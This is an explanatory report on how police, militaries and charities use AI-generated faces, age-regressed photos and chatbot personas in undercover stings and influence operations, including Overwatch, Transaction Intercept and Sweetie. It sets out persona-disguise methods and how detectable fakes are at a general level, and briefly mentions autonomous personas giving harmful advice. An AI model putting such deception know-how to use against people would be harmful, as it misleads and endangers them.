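# Police and intelligence use of synthetic personas and AI-generated content

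## What is a synthetic persona, and what did AI change about undercover work online?

A synthetic persona is an online identity for a person who does not exist, with a face, voice, biography or messages made wholly or partly by AI. Police forces, intelligence services and militaries have long used false identities online to get close to suspects, watch closed groups and spread messages without showing who sent them. Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. These agencies can use it to create the parts of a false identity that an officer used to write, borrow or act out.

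The operator is the officer, soldier or contractor who controls a persona. A decoy is a persona that poses as a potential victim, usually a child, so that offenders reveal themselves. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does, and it is covert when the sponsor stays hidden. A detective running a sting wants one identity that stays convincing through weeks of close attention from one suspect, while a propagandist running an influence operation wants hundreds that look real at a glance to thousands of strangers.

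States can also use AI-made people openly. In May 2022, police in Rotterdam released a deepfake, a clip in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they never did. It showed Sedar Soares, a 13-year-old footballer who was shot dead in 2003 while throwing snowballs with friends. In the film, he walks across a football pitch among relatives, friends and former teachers, then asks viewers who know more to come forward. The police made it with his family and announced that it was a deepfake. Holroyd (2022) reports in *'World first': Dutch police use 'deepfake' video in appeal over boy's murder* that they had a dozen tips by the next day, though officers still had to check them. The film is not a synthetic persona, because Sedar was a real boy. It also differs from covert uses in that it didn't depend on deception, whereas a covert operation fails once the other side learns that the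 person isn't there.

### Undercover accounts before generative AI

In 2010 agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) arrested Sondra Arquiett, a New York woman, in a drug case and seized her phone. One of them built a Facebook page in her name, hoping to trick her friends and associates into giving away what they knew. He filled it with pictures from the phone, including one of her posing on the hood of a BMW and a close-up with her young son and niece. Arquiett sued in 2013, alleging that the agent had kept the page up for at least three months and used it to contact dangerous people, making her look like a government informant.

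The Justice Department first argued that she had "implicitly consented" by giving agents access to her phone. In January 2015 it settled for $134,000 without admitting wrongdoing, as Tucker (2015) reported in *US settles case over fake Facebook page*. The settlement did not bar the DEA from doing the same again.

An AI-generated face would have spared Arquiett and the two children, but it would have been useless for that job because the operation relied on her friends trusting her. Invented people suit operations among strangers, while reaching a suspect's own circle still requires an agent to impersonate someone the circle knows. AI makes that impersonation easier too.

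The US military's problem, by contrast, was scale. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, bought software for troops to create and run false identities online. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Centcom paid Ntrepid, a San Diego company, $2.7 million. In June 2010 the military had asked for fifty user licences with ten personas per user, or 500 identities. If the purchase matched the request, each identity cost about $5,400, not including the staff time to run it.

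Most of the money went on disguising the personas. An internet address can reveal a computer's location, so the software supplied false ones that let a persona seem to log on from almost anywhere. The military also wanted each persona to keep a stable address, so that it would look like the same person over time. The operator's screen showed the time, weather and news of the place where the persona supposedly lived. The Washington Times reported, based on documents and officials, that the personas entered extremist groups and in some cases spread disinformation among them. A Centcom spokesman said the programme stayed off sites owned by US companies and did not target Americans. Facebook, asked about such software, said that false identities broke its rules.

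Nothing in that package could hold a conversation, so troops did the talking themselves, as detectives did in police stings. In one sting followed by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, a detective kept at least three chats going at once while posing as a 13-year-old girl, a role he had learned over six years on the job. His team had begun talking to the men weeks before the arrests. It ran such operations about three times a year and wanted more investigators.

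### What AI replaces

Without AI, an operator needs a photograph of a real person, and that person may be found. In 2019 the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist began offering free images of faces that belonged to no one. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another compares them with real ones until the fakes pass. Visitors got a random face each time they refreshed the page and could not control how it looked. Collars, earrings and glasses often came out wrong, and people learned to spot these errors.

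The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab described the next step, diffusion models, in *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*. These models start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until the picture fits a written description. An operator can generate a woman of a given age, nationality and dress, then generate her again in front of the Eiffel Tower and the Pyramids to give the persona a photo album. These pictures have their own telltale signs, such as studio lighting, flawless skin and occasional misshapen hands. Some operators also carelessly leave the image generator's watermark in the corner, as on the profile pictures of fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Russian party in Moldova.

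An invented face is less useful when a suspect asks for a new selfie in a particular pose. The officer can instead take the photo and alter it with software. Age regression, the alteration police use most in child protection, makes an adult officer look like a minor. In *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*, a Hartford police lieutenant said it makes the officer look credible and avoids using real children's pictures, which he considered unethical. Software that alters each video frame quickly enough can also give the officer a different face on a video call.

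Software can give a persona a voice in two ways. Text-to-speech reads typed words aloud. Voice conversion changes the timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognisable) of the officer's live speech while keeping the words and rhythm.

Writing a persona's biography used to require someone who knew the place. Centcom wanted personas that were culturally and geographically consistent as well as technically consistent, and an American sergeant inventing a Baghdad shopkeeper would have struggled to get the culture and geography right. A language model can write the home town, the school, the slang and a year of old posts in minutes, and can keep later answers consistent with those details. It can also make mistakes that the operator would miss but any local would notice.

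Conversation took up most of the detectives' time. A language model given the persona's biography and the messages so far can write the next reply. Operations differ mainly in how much of the conversation the operator hands over to the model.

### Four levels of automation

| Level | What AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies a picture | Writes and sends every message |
| 2 | Alters the image of a real officer, in a photo or on video | Poses, speaks and writes |
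| 3 | Drafts the messages | Reads, corrects and sends them |
| 4 | Converses alone | Sets up the persona and reviews what it did |

An operation that combines levels is classified at the highest one, so one that uses an AI portrait and AI-drafted messages is level 3. At levels 1 and 2, the persona looks better but takes the officer as many hours to run as before. From level 3 upward, one operator can run many more personas, and a court may have to ask who chose the words the suspect answered.

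**Level 1** needs little more than an image generator. In Livonia, Michigan, an officer posted an AI-generated portrait of a teenage-looking boy on a dating app and personally wrote the messages. Police arrested the man who drove to meet the supposed boy. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole 2026) bases this account on the officer's affidavit.

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, some real and some generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. People sorted them correctly 85% of the time, though accuracy fell from about 88% among those in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images, so the results conflict less than they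 appear to. But an operator also chooses the best of many attempts, and the suspect has not just been told that some of the faces are fake, so 85% is probably too high for real chats.

The bigger threat to a level 1 persona may be a suspect who asks a chatbot whether the persona's photo is real. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave the same pictures to 19 AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, better than people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. The lowest scorer, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, judged most of the fakes to be real, while Claude Opus 4.8, also near the bottom, labelled 87% of all the pictures as AI-generated. The portraits were a year old by then, and newer image generators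 may fool the same models more often.

**Level 2** has already come up in a jury trial. In 2024 a police officer in Snyder, Texas, testified about a sting in which the suspect received an age-regressed photo of the officer. The jury convicted the suspect after half an hour, according to *Jury Convicts Snyder Man of Attempted Enticement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, 2024). Live video is harder. The best evidence on how it looks to viewers comes from *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of deepfake videos for testing detectors. Human raters took 42% to 50% of the face-swapped clips for real, depending on the tool, compared with 88% of genuine clips. The face-swap figures are rough because they rest on 20 clips or fewer per tool. Still, a face swap that fails about half the time with an attentive viewer is risky for an officer who gets one chance.

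The tools are improving quickly. *UniSwap* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces face and voice together in a streamed video, using a single image and a voice clip. Earlier systems handled the two separately, so the lips and sound could fall out of sync. UniSwap runs at 13.6 frames per second on one data-centre chip, a little over half the frame rate of its training clips, so it is close to real time but still too slow. Swapping the face alone is more advanced. Many of the 17 face-swapping tools in the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) are still imperfect, but some can impersonate a person in real time well enough to threaten banks' identity checks.

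In 2025 criminals used AI to generate every other participant in a Zoom call with a finance chief in Singapore, including his boss, and he then transferred roughly $500,000. Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences* recounts the case and describes a prototype detector that runs on a powerful laptop and warns people during a call. A wary suspect could also use such a detector to spot an undercover officer's synthetic persona.

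**Level 3** is nearly invisible from outside. A message looks the same whether the officer wrote it or approved an AI draft, and only the operator's own logs could show which happened. The quality of the drafts is easier to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a finding that, after five minutes of conversation, people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so with an officer correcting mistakes, the share today is more likely above 77% than below it.

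**Level 4** removes the officer from the exchange. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* established, mostly from public records, that the company Massive Blue sells American police AI-run social media accounts that talk to suspects. The 77% figure applies directly here, but it comes from five-minute chats. Stings last days or weeks, and a five-minute test doesn't measure whether a persona can remember what it said days earlier, refuse some requests without losing the suspect, and avoid getting into trouble by being too eager.

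Speech is less of an obstacle. In another study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. A persona's voice is easier to pass off than a clone, because nobody knows how an invented person ought to sound. Video that combines picture, sound and words seems easier to detect as AI-generated than text or audio alone, which gives an operator good reason to keep a level 4 persona to text.

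### Grading the evidence

Undercover work is secret, so the public learns about it through a few channels of very unequal worth.

*Documented use* appears in court records or forensic reports. The Livonia portrait and the Snyder photo count because officers described them under oath. In forensic reports, researchers or platforms examine accounts and publish how they reached their conclusions. These reports usually provide stronger evidence that accounts are fake than of who runs them. When the same AI-made man turned up on several accounts with small variations, DFRLab could infer a common source, but could not identify the sponsor from the face alone.

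*Reported use* rests on contracts, other public records and officials' own statements. The Centcom purchase proves that the military paid for the software, but not how many personas went live or whether they persuaded any extremists. In Connecticut, Hartford police told reporters that they had used age regression for about two years, and the state police said that they had used it, though not often. Agencies rarely invent such admissions, but neither statement covers how the operations went.

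*Planned or advertised use* covers requests for software, strategy papers, sales material and forecasts. Centcom's personas were in this class in June 2010, when the military had only requested them, and moved to a higher class when it bought them. In January, the University at Buffalo (2026) forecast video-call participants that AI generates entirely in real time. Police use of them belongs in this class, although fraudsters may already have used them. A vendor's count of arrests it credits to its product also belongs here until the product appears in a court file.

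## Which police forces use AI-run undercover profiles, and what have they achieved?

The best-documented buyer of AI-run personas is the sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, between Phoenix and Tucson. Its supplier, the New York company Massive Blue, sells the level 4 accounts described above under the name Overwatch. 404 Media and WIRED disclosed the deal in April 2025 after filing dozens of public records requests, and those records remain the main source on the product.

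### Overwatch in Pinal County

A state grant against human trafficking paid for the $360,000 contract, which covered up to 50 personas in three investigative categories. If all 50 run, each costs $7,200. That is close to the roughly $7,500 in 2024 money that Centcom paid for each identity, but Overwatch's price also covers conducting the conversations. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars, or almost $10,000 a persona. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the contract records.

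Pinal County (2024) placed the agreement on its Board of Supervisors' agenda for 7 August 2024, among the consent items, which boards usually approve together without debate. According to the agenda, Massive Blue operates the platform and would deliver "various crime leads" to the county during a subscription. That wording suggests that the county was buying tips and the company ran the personas. If so, a contractor rather than a deputy was the operator, and a defence lawyer would need to question the company's staff about how they set the persona up.

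Overwatch first scans social media and other online channels for possible suspects. A persona then contacts them by text message or on social media and keeps the conversation going, and the police receive the results as leads. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, named three components in his records requests: a "Virtual Investigator Protection Service", a "Realtime active data aggregation reporter" and an "Investigative Task Force multiplier". The names suggest that Overwatch is sold as a way to keep officers out of suspects' reach, deliver continuous reports and let a small team do the work of a large one. Massive Blue has not explained how the software decides who is a suspect, which is the step that matters most to innocent people because it determines whom the persona contacts.

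Massive Blue's sample personas come with short biographies. Jason is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent, an only child who finds it hard to talk to girls. A 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, has parents from Yemen, speaks the right dialect of Arabic and uses Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as well as several social networks. The company calls her a "honeypot", meaning bait. The other samples include an escort, a pimp, a "college protester" and a recruiter for protests. Few sheriff's offices employ a deputy who could play the Dearborn woman in Arabic for weeks, and they would also have trouble finding one who could check the persona's messages.

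As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests the sheriff's office had made using the profiles. According to Criminal Legal News, the sheriff reported none after six months of use, only a lead in an arson case, although the grant was for trafficking. If those six months had passed by that summer, use began before the board's August meeting, so the office may have started with a trial.

Stings run by people usually produce arrests faster. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* reports that Hartford police made three arrests after putting three age-regressed pictures of a detective in an advertisement on a website suspected of selling sex. The results are not fully comparable with Overwatch's, because a man who answers an advertisement has already come to the police, while a case against a trafficking network can take a year or more. Even so, Overwatch's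 six months without an arrest count against its maker's claim that it is a "force multiplier".

Police could also make an arrest without crediting the software. Criminal Legal News warns that they might treat a bot as a confidential informant and leave its role out of the file. A Florida department once did this with a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones. In Pinal County, though, the sheriff had good reason to announce a success and still reported that there had been no arrests.

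No later arrest, prosecution or court filing linked to Overwatch has become public, and it is unclear whether Pinal County renewed. The product was still getting media coverage in August 2026, when WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) featured Koebler discussing a company that offers AI personas to police departments across the country.

There is less evidence about other customers. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 to try Overwatch in 2023 and did not renew. A spokesperson said it had not met the sheriff's office's needs, which is the closest thing available to a customer's assessment. Cochise County, on the Mexican border, had 83 pages of material about Massive Blue, including email threads, according to correspondence Koebler made public in *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*. The emails show that the county was in contact with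 the company, but not that it bought anything. The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, received a sales presentation and held other records, but these don't show a purchase either.

### Chatbots that wait behind an advertisement

Police were using chatbots as bait years before Overwatch, mostly against men trying to buy sex. The bots reply to people who answer a fake advertisement and do not seek out suspects.

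Early AI-run profiles aimed to deter sex buyers. Around 2017, campaigners in Seattle, with support from Microsoft, ran a bot that posed as a sex worker. One of them told the BBC's *The chatbot taking on Seattle's sex trade* that it was not being used for arrests, though it might be in future. AEquitas' *How Artificial Intelligence Is Tracking Sex Traffickers* describes a similar tool for police, who could choose a teenage, adult or inexperienced persona. The bot discussed prices, services and a meeting place until the buyer made clear he would pay. It then warned him that the person he was messaging could have been a trafficking victim and that police now had his details, and sent a link to counselling.

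A release from the Cook County Sheriff's Office, which covers Chicago, gives the fullest public results for any such bot. It is undated but mentions that week's polar vortex, which places it in early 2019. Two dozen police agencies took part in a three-week operation against sex buyers, and seven of them used a bot made by the company childsafe.ai. The bot engaged 1,477 would-be buyers in conversations totaling nearly 8,500 messages, fewer than six per buyer. New York's police accounted for 575 of those contacts, the most of any agency.

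The operation as a whole led to more than 390 arrests, but officers made most of them the usual way, by meeting men who had answered advertisements. The release links only one arrest to the bot. The police concluded that the man was a habitual buyer because he had sent more than 350 texts to the bot's numbers and phoned them nine times. The bot was meant to deter buyers, so a single arrest doesn't mean it failed, but the figures don't show how many of the other 1,476 stopped trying to buy sex.

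The main successor to these bots is Transaction Intercept, made by Street Grace, a non-profit that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. It can deter buyers or help police arrest them. More than 100 Microsoft volunteers set out to build it in 2019, according to Street Grace's *How a Team of Volunteers at BBDO, Microsoft, and Law Enforcement Agencies*. They developed its chatbot, Gracie, from transcripts of predators talking to victims in ongoing investigations and from text chats with students at local universities. Gracie can use hundreds of personas. A conversation can end with an automatic warning, or the software can pass it to police or to a trained volunteer who tries to talk the man out of buying sex.

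In 2026, Shively, Rogers, Furlong and Brooke Ruffin credited the tool with more than 700,000 text exchanges and over 25,000 identified sex buyers in more than 75 American cities. Rogers is Street Grace's chief executive, Ruffin is a vice president there and Shively advises it, so these figures come largely from the vendor. They also measure demand more than police results, because when a man texts a decoy, police get his phone number but still have to find out who he is and whether he was serious.

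The New York Police Department's *Transaction Intercept Tool* (2026), a public policy dated 3 March, describes how the department intends to use the same software. An officer chooses the features of a persona that appears to be a child, and the platform assigns it a phone number. The department puts that number in decoy advertisements on sites associated with sex trafficking. When somebody writes, a language model interprets the message and matches it to a reply that people wrote beforehand, after consulting police. The model generates no text. Officers can watch every conversation live and take over, and they arrest the buyer once they have probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires.

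This is level 4 on the four-level scale, but it is a borderline case of a synthetic persona because people wrote every line and the AI only chooses which one to send. Its conversations are safer than Overwatch's, since it can't improvise a threat, a promise or harmful advice. Criminal Legal News warns that Overwatch's persona might reach a trafficking victim instead of a trafficker, or tell a desperate person to commit suicide, as other chatbots have done. With fixed replies, though, a suspect who asks something unexpected will get an answer that doesn't quite fit.

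The NYPD's Transaction Intercept also never writes first, and its designers programmed it to avoid mentioning sex for sale or money until the buyer does. Both rules help if a defendant later claims entrapment. The platform keeps messages and location data indefinitely, even from people who write once and drop out. It deletes pictures after 30 days unless officers have exported them, and officers may run a picture through facial recognition.

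Sorted by the three classes of evidence, the American cases look like this:

| Agency | Tool | Evidence | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinal County sheriff | Overwatch | Reported use: contract, agenda, officials' answers | No arrests after six months; one arson lead |
| Yuma County sheriff | Overwatch | Reported use: spokesperson's statement | Trial not renewed |
| Cochise County sheriff; Texas Department of Public Safety | Overwatch | Advertised: emails and a sales presentation | None |
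| Seven agencies in 2019 | childsafe.ai bot | Reported use: Cook County Sheriff's Office | 1,477 contacts, one arrest |
| New York Police Department | Transaction Intercept | Planned: the department "intends" to use it | None |
| Police in over 75 cities | Transaction Intercept | Advertised: Shively and colleagues, mostly vendor staff and advisers | 25,000 buyers identified |

None of these counts as documented use. The Livonia portrait and the Snyder photograph do, so the strongest evidence of AI in undercover policing is for its simplest forms.

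All six rows in the table are American, mainly because journalists there could demand records and New York City requires its police to publish such policies. Overwatch's first customers became public only after a county supervisor asked questions and a reporter followed up. Police in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, as well as US immigration and border agencies, could run similar personas without leaving a comparable public record, so little can be inferred from their absence from the table.

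### Personas aimed at protesters

Massive Blue offered police personas for use with protesters as well as with people who try to buy sex from children. Its documents list "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists beside suspected drug and human traffickers as people on whom Overwatch could gather intelligence. A man who tries to buy sex from a child is already committing a crime when he writes to a decoy, but a student organising a march is acting lawfully, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both the march and the conversations that go into planning it.

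Dave Maass, who directs investigations at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was unclear what problem the product was meant to solve. He told 404 Media, in remarks that Liberty Nation reprinted, that neither escorts nor college protesters worried him, and he questioned whether the tool would be effective at anything except violating protesters' rights. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, also ran a critical column, *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, which warned of unchecked state power and called for constitutional safeguards.

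The objection had more force because, by April 2025, the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza, as 404 Media pointed out. A foreign student who confided in a fake fellow protester could have lost the right to stay in the country without being charged with a crime. The profiles could also harm protesters without any official action. Protesters who know that a new member may be police software have reason to distrust newcomers, and a protest movement depends on recruiting them.

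Police have used invented people to infiltrate protest groups before. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the Memphis Police Department ran a Facebook account for a fictional protester called "Bob Smith" to connect with local activists. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department's monitoring of activists, including through that account, had violated a 1978 court order against political surveillance, which Memphis had agreed to after an earlier scandal. Most American cities have no equivalent order, so the ruling doesn't make such accounts illegal elsewhere. Officers had to spend time running "Bob Smith", a limit that largely disappears at level 4.

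404 Media's documents show that Massive Blue offered Overwatch personas for use against protesters, but no agency, including Yuma, has publicly admitted using one that way. Pinal County's money came from a trafficking grant, which would make a fake college protester hard to justify. The objection therefore so far applies to what Massive Blue sells rather than to any particular force's known conduct.

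Police would answer that some protests turn violent and that plainclothes officers already attend public meetings. That argument could justify a persona that reads public posts, but it works badly for the recruiter, because police would be persuading people to take part in the activity they were monitoring.

New York's rules for the Transaction Intercept chatbot show that a police department can set limits in advance. The NYPD bars the tool from political investigations. Only its Intelligence Division may conduct those investigations under the Handschu guidelines, which came out of a lawsuit that activists filed in 1971 over police spying. But the ban covers only this chatbot, and the policy does not prevent the Intelligence Division from using other AI personas.

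### Would disclosure endanger investigations?

Massive Blue would not tell reporters which departments use Overwatch or how many arrests it has helped to make. Its founder said the company could not risk jeopardising investigations and further endangering trafficking victims. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a Pinal County supervisor, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets" and that he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys".

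Some of the reasons for secrecy are sound. A trafficker who learned an active persona's name, photograph or phone number could avoid it, and might take revenge on a real woman he mistook for the informant. Publishing how the software picks suspects would help them evade it. The sample biographies are less sensitive because the company can easily replace them.

But a customer list or a count of arrests would not identify any persona. Trade secrets protect a company from competitors but do nothing for victims. The chief deputy did not separate the two reasons, so Cavanaugh couldn't tell which details would endanger a case and which would only embarrass the vendor.

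Other agencies have published details that Massive Blue withholds. The Cook County Sheriff's Office named the company behind its bot, listed how many people each of the seven agencies had engaged, and warned buyers that any advertisement they answered could lead to arrest. The operation was partly meant to deter buyers, so publicity helped it. Overwatch is supposed to infiltrate networks over time, so its operators have more to lose from exposure.

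New York is a closer comparison because its police want to build criminal cases and still had to publish a policy under the city's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act. The published rules give suspects a clue that a supposed child who never mentions money or sex first might be a bot. The NYPD accepted that risk, perhaps because many real people are just as reticent. The policy also covers questions that Criminal Legal News could not get answered about Overwatch, such as whether anyone can tamper with the messages. Users cannot alter data on the New York platform, and a log records who opened or exported it.

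Disclosures in Arizona and Texas test the secrecy argument more directly. The Cochise County sheriff's office in Arizona reviewed its 83 pages on Massive Blue and released them to Koebler for a copying fee of $41.50. The Texas Department of Public Safety at first released some records with redactions and asked the state's attorney general whether it could withhold others. It released more after the ruling, according to correspondence published by Koebler (2024) in *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)*. Neither agency is known to have lost a case as a result, but neither is known to have had a case that used Overwatch.

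Cavanaugh sat on the board that had to approve the agreement. Pinal County listed it on the August agenda next to a deal letting Law & Crime, a maker of television crime series, film the sheriff's deputies at work.

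## How do police use AI images of children who do not exist?

While Overwatch had led to no publicly known arrests, detectives with a much simpler tool were putting men in prison. They made an ordinary, non-sexual picture of a child who does not exist, posted it or sent it to a suspect, and typed the messages themselves. The method is older than generative AI. A Dutch charity tried it on a large scale in 2013, but European police were unenthusiastic.

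### Sweetie

Terre des Hommes, a children's rights charity, had noticed that brothels in the Philippines seemed to hold fewer children than before. Its staff found that adults were instead forcing many of the children to perform sex acts in front of webcams, often from their own homes, while customers watched from abroad. Hans Guyt, who directed the project, told reporters why ordinary policing missed the customers: "The predator won't come forward. The victim won't come forward."

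The charity built a lifelike computer model of a ten-year-old Filipina girl. For ten weeks, researchers in a warehouse on the outskirts of Amsterdam used her in video chat rooms and answered the men who approached. They called her Sweetie because men in those rooms used that name most often. They kept her clothed for moral and legal reasons, and Guyt said they solicited nothing unless a man offered it first.

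According to Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers*, the team recorded more than 20,000 webcam conversations with men from 71 countries. The BBC's *Computer-generated 'Sweetie' catches online predators* gives 20,000 as the number of men, but some may have had more than one conversation, so the count of conversations is safer. About 1,000 men offered the virtual girl money. The researchers identified them from evidence such as Skype and social media profiles, and traced 254 to the United States, 110 to the United Kingdom and 103 to India.

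Leiden University also writes that 15 "chatbots" were active, but these were more likely accounts that people ran by hand than software. The university adds that four researchers played the girl, and the BBC's reporter watched one of them log on as her. Hand-run accounts would put Sweetie at level 1, with computer animation in place of an AI portrait.

Firstpost's *Dutch activists track alleged child abusers with help of digital 'girl'* reported that the charity passed the 1,000 men's details to Interpol. The charity also gave details of the conversations to Europol, the European Union's police agency. A Europol spokesman responded that only law enforcement should run criminal investigations that use intrusive surveillance. Andy Baker of Britain's National Crime Agency also thought the work was best left to specialists, but he praised the campaign for raising awareness and promised to look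 at the information.

Arrests followed in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Poland. Only one was based solely on the chats. In most of the other cases, police used the chat as a reason to search the man's home and arrested him for possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody has a full count, because police forces do not routinely report back to the charity. No arrests are listed for the United States or India, which together accounted for over a third of the names. Police there may have done nothing, or they may have acted without telling the charity.

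The 1,000 names are a much better measure of demand than of how many men were brought to justice. The house searches are the more impressive result, because they suggest that some men who would pay an imaginary child were also keeping images of real children.

The BBC reported in 2013 that Sweetie would not be used again, but Terre des Hommes returned to the idea with Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that would hold the conversations itself so that the project could operate on a larger scale. Leiden University repeats an estimate that 750,000 men are looking for sex with children online at any moment, in more than 40,000 public chat rooms. The basis for that estimate is unclear, but even a tenth as many rooms would have been too many for four researchers to cover.

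Sweetie 2.0 would be a level 4 persona, meant to frighten men off as well as identify them. Terre des Hommes was still developing the bot around 2016, when lawyers at Leiden and Tilburg universities presented their findings on which countries could prosecute a man for approaching a virtual child. They also found that the bot could not lawfully approach anyone in a chat room or encourage online sex with a man who was not soliciting it. New York's police adopted similar limits for Transaction Intercept a decade later.

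### The Livonia case, step by step

American police use the simpler version, in which an officer writes the messages. The Livonia case is the best one to follow closely because Cole's account is based on an affidavit. McKailey Scott, who wrote the affidavit and posed as the boy, is an officer on an FBI task force and works with a Livonia police unit that looks for people who sexually exploit children.

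Scott opened an account on Taimi, a dating app for queer people, under the name Caleb. The profile had an AI-generated picture of a teenage-looking boy and gave no age. A man messaged the account first. According to CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*, the messages began on 23 September 2026. The two moved to WhatsApp, and within minutes the man asked how old Caleb was. Scott answered 15. The man replied that he was interested and made the conversation sexual.

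Scott then had to identify him. She or a colleague checked his phone number in CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of personal records, and ran pictures of his face through Clearview AI, a face recognition service. The searches produced a name.

Over the following days, the man and "Caleb" exchanged explicit messages, and he planned to drive to Michigan on his day off, when he believed the boy's parents would be out. Police tracked his car with Flock, a network of cameras that read number plates (also reported by Komer, 2026, in *Illinois school employee arrested trying to meet Livonia teen for sex*), though he was also texting "Caleb" updates from the road. Officers arrested him at a park when he got out of the car. Two hours after he was booked into jail, he asked to see Scott and, by Scott's account, admitted everything, including that he worked at a high school in Illinois. Prosecutors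 charged him with travelling to engage in illicit sexual conduct, a federal crime, but no court has yet tested the affidavit.

The portrait served only to get the man to write. It could not establish Caleb's age, because a teenage-looking face may belong to someone of 19, and the profile was on a dating app. The age came from a typed answer, and if the man had stopped writing after that, Scott would have had no case. The invented picture was the least intrusive of the four commercial tools police used. The other three worked on records of real people, and two of them, face recognition and number-plate cameras, depend on collecting data about huge numbers of people who are not suspected of anything.

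### Age regression and the spread of the tactic

Police were altering officers' faces before image generators became popular. The Mercury News reported in January 2022 that an officer in Contra Costa County, California, had used age regression to appear to an elementary school teacher as a 13-year-old boy. In the Snyder case in Texas, an officer posed as a 13-year-old girl, and a 38-year-old man brought whiskey, Skittles and a towel to a park to meet her. He received ten years in prison.

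In the newest age-regression case, in Bloomfield, Connecticut, a police officer used AI to look younger and posed as a girl. A 24-year-old man kept chatting with her after she said she was 14, and asked her for pictures. Prosecutors charged him with enticing a minor and attempted risk of injury to a child, and a court set bail at $95,000. Cole dates the arrest to August 2026, but links to a Hartford Courant report of 28 May, so it must have happened by then. Accounts also differ on whether the officer sent videos or still pictures.

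The Hartford advertisement, unlike the Bloomfield chat, showed the officer's altered pictures beside a list of sexual acts for sale, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*. The detective made clear by text that she was 15, but three men, aged 34, 56 and 85, still arranged to meet her at a hotel. The 85-year-old had told her he was in his thirties.

A unit in Douglas County, Colorado, does something similar, according to Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators*, published in June 2026. Its officers use AI images to look younger and wait for adults to start the conversation. A prosecutor, Abby Hegarty, reads the messages to check that each suspect knew the supposed child's age and that police did not push him into the crime. In April the unit posted advertisements as 14-year-old girls and got hundreds of replies. Five men came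 to a hotel, and investigators found grounds for five more cases, for a total of ten in two days. The county had 14 cases in all of the previous year.

AI probably explains little of that jump. The unit had grown from one investigator to three full-time detectives and a part-timer, and the sting concentrated their work into two days. George Brauchler, the district attorney, said extra investigators could be kept busy every day. His remark fits levels 1 and 2, where officers' hours are the limit.

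The longest known sentence, 12 years, went to Marcell Meyer, a South African living in northern New York. In 2025 prosecutors charged him with sending CSAM to other users of a social networking app, including an undercover agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, who he believed was a 13-year-old girl. Unlike in the other cases, he sent real abuse images, so his crime did not depend on a planned meeting with a child who did not exist.

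| Where | Persona | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa County, California | Boy of 13 | 2 | No published outcome |
| Snyder, Texas | Girl of 13 | 2 | Conviction, ten years in prison |
| Hartford, Connecticut | Girl of 15 | 2 | Three arrests |
| Bloomfield, Connecticut | Girl of 14 | 2 | Two charges, $95,000 bail |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Girls of 14 | Probably 2 | Ten cases in two days |
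| Northern New York (federal) | Girl of 13 | Probably 1 | 12 years in prison |
| Livonia, Michigan | Boy of 15 | 1 | Federal charge |

None of these cases is known to have gone beyond level 2, and they have led to two long prison sentences, a result Overwatch has not matched. It is harder to tell how much the pictures helped, because detectives caught men through typed messages for decades before age regression was available, and no police force has published how many more suspects reply, or keep talking, after receiving a picture.

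The table also probably misses many uses. *South African Man Living in Jefferson County Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, 2025), which announced the Meyer case, does not mention AI. Forbes revealed the agents' use of AI images in March 2026. Mike Lawlor, a criminal justice professor who advised a former governor of Connecticut on crime, did not know that police were using AI to make themselves look younger, although forces in that state were already doing so. A working group of nine Hartford-area departments says it uses the technique sparingly but gives no numbers.

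### Decoys as evidence against platforms

New Mexico used an invented child to build a case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Investigators for the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened a Snapchat account for a 14-year-old girl called Heather and gave it AI-generated pictures. The state alleges that Snapchat's recommendations then connected her with accounts whose names openly advertised an interest in abusing children. Torrez sued Snap in September 2024.

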